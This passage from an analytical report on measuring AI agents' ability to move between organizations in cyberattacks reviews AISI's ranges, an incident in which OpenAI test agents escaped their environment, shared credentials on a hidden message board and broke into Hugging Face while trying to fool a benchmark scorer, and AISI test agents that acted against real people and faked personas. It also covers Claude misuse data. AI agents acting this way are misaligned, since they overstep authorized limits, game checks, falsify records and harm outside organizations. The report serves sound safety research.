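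Reviewing the code produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through them. A model's own description of a weakness is poor evidence that an intruder could use it, so evaluators should count an agent as having gained access only when it has done so.

The other two methods both found a previously unknown flaw that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps and required no action by the victims. One model found the attack for less than £150, and model fees for the whole project were less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw, which they have since fixed.

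Competent engineers had introduced this flaw by mistake in a system they used for their own work, so at least some of the ability that agents show in ranges carries over to real cloud systems. The exercise also includes features that Zero Energy omits, such as cloud permissions and the monitoring of a working organization.

A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system recognized some of it as unusual, including repeated attempts to take on other identities. The lack of penalties for alerts in AISI's older ranges could therefore inflate scores a lot or a little, depending on what monitoring the victim has installed. A customer can't choose its supplier's monitoring, but weak monitoring there could give an intruder time to find the customer's credentials.

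The case study is a weaker measurement than the ranges. AISI reports no success rates, so the study shows that a model can find such an attack but not how often it would. The agents started from a helpful position, and nobody was trying to remove them. One organization's platform also can't represent cloud systems in general, although the UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published the results of a similar exercise.

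AISI lists "supply-chain security weaknesses" among the flaws that the models found and exploited. Of the findings, these are the closest to movement between organizations because they concern a company's dependence on outside software or services. But AISI doesn't describe any agent using such a weakness to enter another organization, and it could authorize attacks on its own platform but not on its suppliers.

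Keeping agents inside the permitted systems is also a practical problem for AISI. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people during a range evaluation in July 2026, and it had resumed most of its evaluation work by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its new controls on internet access are sensible, but they may make it harder to include real cloud identity services, which outside companies run over the internet. A more realistic test of movement between organizations would therefore probably need simulated versions of those services, and evidence that they accept and reject credentials as the real ones do.

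## Records of incidents and misuse

None of the tests of AI agents described so far involved two real companies. In July 2026, however, hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face used credentials across several separately owned organizations, the clearest public case of its kind. That month, agents in AISI's tests also made failed attempts against outsiders. Anthropic has catalogued a year of deliberate misuse of its Claude models. Such records cover incidents with real owners and defenders, which tests lack, but they are hard to turn into a measurement.

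### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to capture a flag by exploiting a specified flaw in a piece of software. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents left their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI ran on its research network. They then looked for material about the benchmark, guessing that Hugging Face might host it. The table shows whose systems they entered, in order.

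| Whose systems | Dates in July | What gave the agents access | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | From July 9 | A weakness in the customer's application | Full control of the customer's rented workspace, which they used as an outside base |
| A user of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | July 9 to 13 | A credential already exposed online | A place to keep files and stolen credentials |
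| Users of Hugging Face | From July 10 | 14 credentials exposed in a public dataset | The ability to upload to Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face itself | July 11 to 13 | Weaknesses in its systems, then credentials found inside | 41 data-processing workers, four private code repositories and control of several groups of machines |

The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face worker to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure in less than 13 hours. They also found credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system.

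The agents did much less to Hugging Face's customers. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents proposed a change to its private code, but it never became part of the software. Modal says its platform was not compromised, and OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond the one user's account.

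Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, from July 9 to July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents were inside its systems for only about the last two and a half days. The count comes largely from logs on the agents' base outside Hugging Face, so it includes actions they took elsewhere and may miss others.

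METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

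### How the accounts fit together

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system but did not know which model was involved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also did not know that its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

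An alert on OpenAI's network on July 19 led its staff to the Organization 1 account, where they found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these, and its own investigation had turned up the same account and one of OpenAI's server names. By then, the attack had been over for a week. Separate ownership made defense harder because each company had logs of only part of the path. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On June 27, its monitoring caught agents scanning its research network, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

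The public account changed as more evidence came in. Hugging Face had not named the software through which the agents reached the internet, but OpenAI did so on July 28. Fortune (2026) compares the two accounts. Hugging Face later corrected the length of the campaign and its description of the datasets, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On July 30, Hugging Face also clarified that the developers of ExploitGym were not involved in the incident and that an unknown third party had set up the application hosted on Modal.

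The accounts still differ in places. OpenAI counts 14 working Hugging Face credentials found on July 10, while METR mentions two. The accounts also give different motives. OpenAI and Hugging Face describe an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR found that the agents could already generate the flags, but wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had captured them in the intended way, and were mainly trying to find out how to fool it.

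This affects whether the attack counts as a success. OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, and the agents did download private benchmark files. But METR saw no sign that they had found a general way to fool the scorer, at least by July 13. Judged strictly by whether the agents completed the whole attack chain, the attack reached Hugging Face's internal systems but did not clearly achieve the agents' final goal.

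### What kind of crossing it was

The incident meets some requirements for measuring movement between organizations better than any published test does. The organizations were actually separate and had their own defenders. Nobody gave the agents a credential for Hugging Face or suggested attacking it, so they had to find the target and a way in themselves.

The agents found their first credentials on the open internet, where the owners had exposed them by mistake, and did not take them from the Modal customer or OpenAI. The agents worked from the Modal customer's workspace, but Hugging Face had no reason to trust that workspace and gave it no special access. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but its report describes no use of that relationship. The menuPass group, by contrast, entered its victims' systems with accounts the victims had given to their service providers.

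The agents came closest to the menuPass pattern once inside Hugging Face, where they used their access to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. As in the Salesloft case, a break-in at a provider exposed a customer's data, but here the data was on the provider's own systems. The agents also collected dozens of keys for other companies' services. OpenAI does not name any company that the agents entered with those keys.

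The attack is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can find credentials, work out who will accept them and use them against a separately owned company. It is much weaker evidence that they can use a supplier's business relationship with a customer to get into the customer's network. The agents had little reason to try this, since their target was at Hugging Face.

The incident also doesn't show that one agent could do all this. The agent that found the Hugging Face credentials posted them for the others, and a different agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's machines. Others coordinated the work or tried to extend the access. METR thinks the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, though METR did not test this. The group worked without human help, but it meets the fourth requirement only if the evaluator counts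 700 agents as one attacker.

### Attempts during the institute's tests

On July 25, less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended, an agent that AISI was testing began to act against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had disabled the developers' misuse filters. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs.

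Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. If accepted, the code could have opened a route into other organizations that used the project. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

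The results are evidence of what agents will attempt, but reveal little about how good they are at it. None of the most serious attempts succeeded, but one cautious maintainer is a small sample of defenders, and an agent might well fool a less careful reviewer. AISI acknowledges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real, or how far they believed they were still in an exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to think that no permitted solution existed, but agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

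### People who misuse Claude

In the records that Guru and colleagues studied, by contrast, people set the goals. The researchers mapped 13,873 observed activities from 832 accounts banned by Anthropic, covering March 2025 to March 2026, to ATT&CK and found examples of every tactic it then included.

Most of the activity was preparation. Two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, while lateral movement made up only 0.7% of the observations. Attacks on cloud infrastructure and company login systems were also less common than in cyberattacks generally. Attackers may get little help from AI at these stages, or they may use other tools for them. The data cannot show how well Claude would have performed if more attackers had asked for help with these stages.

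Anthropic also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, from 0 to 100. The score adds three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, covers how much the model and the interface could contribute to the harm.
- Impact, worth up to 30, covers the actual or potential consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition to notice partial warning signs. Suppose an inexperienced user with no harmful intent accidentally gets the model to produce a dangerous, self-spreading attack. The account would get full marks for vulnerability and impact and none for threat, which add up to 65 but would multiply to zero.

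Adding its components together makes ARiES useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it is a poor measure of ability. It also has no component for who owns the attacked systems, so someone who attacks ten unrelated companies could receive the same score as someone who goes through a supplier into ten of its customers.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. The link between lateral movement and high scores may be partly circular, since they say lateral movement is one of the most heavily weighted activities in their scoring.

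The highest-scoring case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic labels GTG-1002. Its operators chose the strategy and directed the final removal of data, and Claude Code carried out most of the steps in between. It found credentials inside a victim's cloud systems and used them to move further. The campaign compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries and involved lateral movement within several organizations, but Guru and colleagues do not describe access at one victim leading into another.

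Every observation fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but the agent's orchestration of the whole attack did not. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the company was discussing with MITRE how to include such behavior. The Hugging Face attack involved orchestration on a larger scale. A list of its techniques would leave out the coordination among 700 agents, which was probably the most unusual thing about it.

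### The limits of incident evidence

Incidents have an important advantage over tests because nobody designed them to be solvable. Hugging Face's defenders were protecting a working business and did not know that an attack was coming. The attack happened over a weekend, a detail that a test designer might well have overlooked. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

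An incident record seldom provides a success rate, however, because the number of attempts is unknown. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, but OpenAI redacted the exact figure. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would be 3.5% of 20,000 or 1.4% of 50,000. Neither percentage would be a good estimate of what one agent will do, because the agents copied one another, which makes their attacks statistically closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. Of the 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

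The public record also leaves out attacks that nobody detected or that victims kept private. Anthropic's data covers only accounts that the company caught and could describe in enough detail. Someone who used another developer's model, or ran an open model on their own computers, would not appear in it.

Incidents also lack controls. An evaluator would want to rerun the July attack without the message board, or with a single agent, to learn which of its features mattered. METR could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. GPT-5.6 Sol does not offer a clean comparison because its agents could use what a stronger group of agents had discovered. One Sol agent read protected data with a credential from the message board, and another reproduced an existing attack but failed to get further access.

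METR's investigation is valuable because its staff read evidence that no other outsider has seen. They worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 agent transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report.

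METR had so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the original agents had deliberately falsified, though METR found only small tests of such falsification.

The extent of the break-in was outside METR's scope, and METR relied on the two companies for some of the technical details. Information about what the agents did and did not reach therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Both have reasons to play down the damage, but each held evidence that the other could check. The matching credentials are good confirmation that the agents crossed from one company's systems into the other's. The claim that they accessed only five customer datasets has less independent support.

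Other disclosures give less detail. Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. These may be better evidence of ability than AISI's case, because the most serious attempts in that case failed. But they add little here until it is clear whether any agent used access at one organization to enter another.

Finally, the conditions in July were unusual. OpenAI had removed safeguards, given some agents enough budget to run for days and set many of them tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

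At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR does not know why but suspects that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. These events do not show that its defenders stopped the whole attack, or that the agents had reached the limit of their ability.

### Had existing evaluations predicted it?

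The chance that an agent causes an incident is the chance that it tries something harmful multiplied by the chance that it succeeds when it tries. An agent that tries in 1% of runs and succeeds half the time causes incidents in 0.5% of runs, and so does an agent that tries in half its runs and succeeds 1% of the time. Incident records often show only this combined rate. In cyber evaluations, evaluators instruct the agent to attack, so the results measure how often it succeeds when it tries and give almost no information about how often it would try.

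The evaluations gave partial warning of what agents could do. By July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had each completed AISI's 32-step company network in some of their runs, so it was reasonable to expect that a strong agent could get through a real company with ordinary weaknesses. But that range had no defenders and only one owner, and the results did not show what hundreds of agents could do by sharing their discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every run of the hardened range Zero Energy, although Sol agents had taken part in the July attack. The difference may be due to help from the other agents or to weaker defenses at Hugging Face.

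There were also warnings about what agents were inclined to do, but mostly outside formal evaluations. In Mayoral-Vilches's experiments, agents had attacked the platform running the exercise when other routes failed. OpenAI had a closer precedent in its own logs from May 26, when agents in an unrelated research run used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI discovered only later, when it reviewed old records, that one of the research model's training runs had made the model increasingly likely to probe systems outside its task.

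None of this was a forecast that agents would leave a test and break into another company. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and discussed what surprised her about it. One well-informed person's surprise is modest evidence that specialists did not expect the attack, even if some had long warned about this general kind of behavior.

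OpenAI has since built an evaluation of how often models attack infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and harness that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is encouraging about the risk of accidents like the one in July. But it concerns the first factor, and a model that rarely attacks on its own initiative may be just as able to attack when asked.

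The distinction between a model's tendency to attack unprompted and its ability to attack matters most for deliberate misuse, where a person supplies the intention. GTG-1002's operators needed Claude only to follow instructions and do the work well. A low rate of spontaneous attacks would reassure a company that runs its own agents, but a supplier's customers would also need to know how well the same model performs for an intruder who has bypassed its safeguards.
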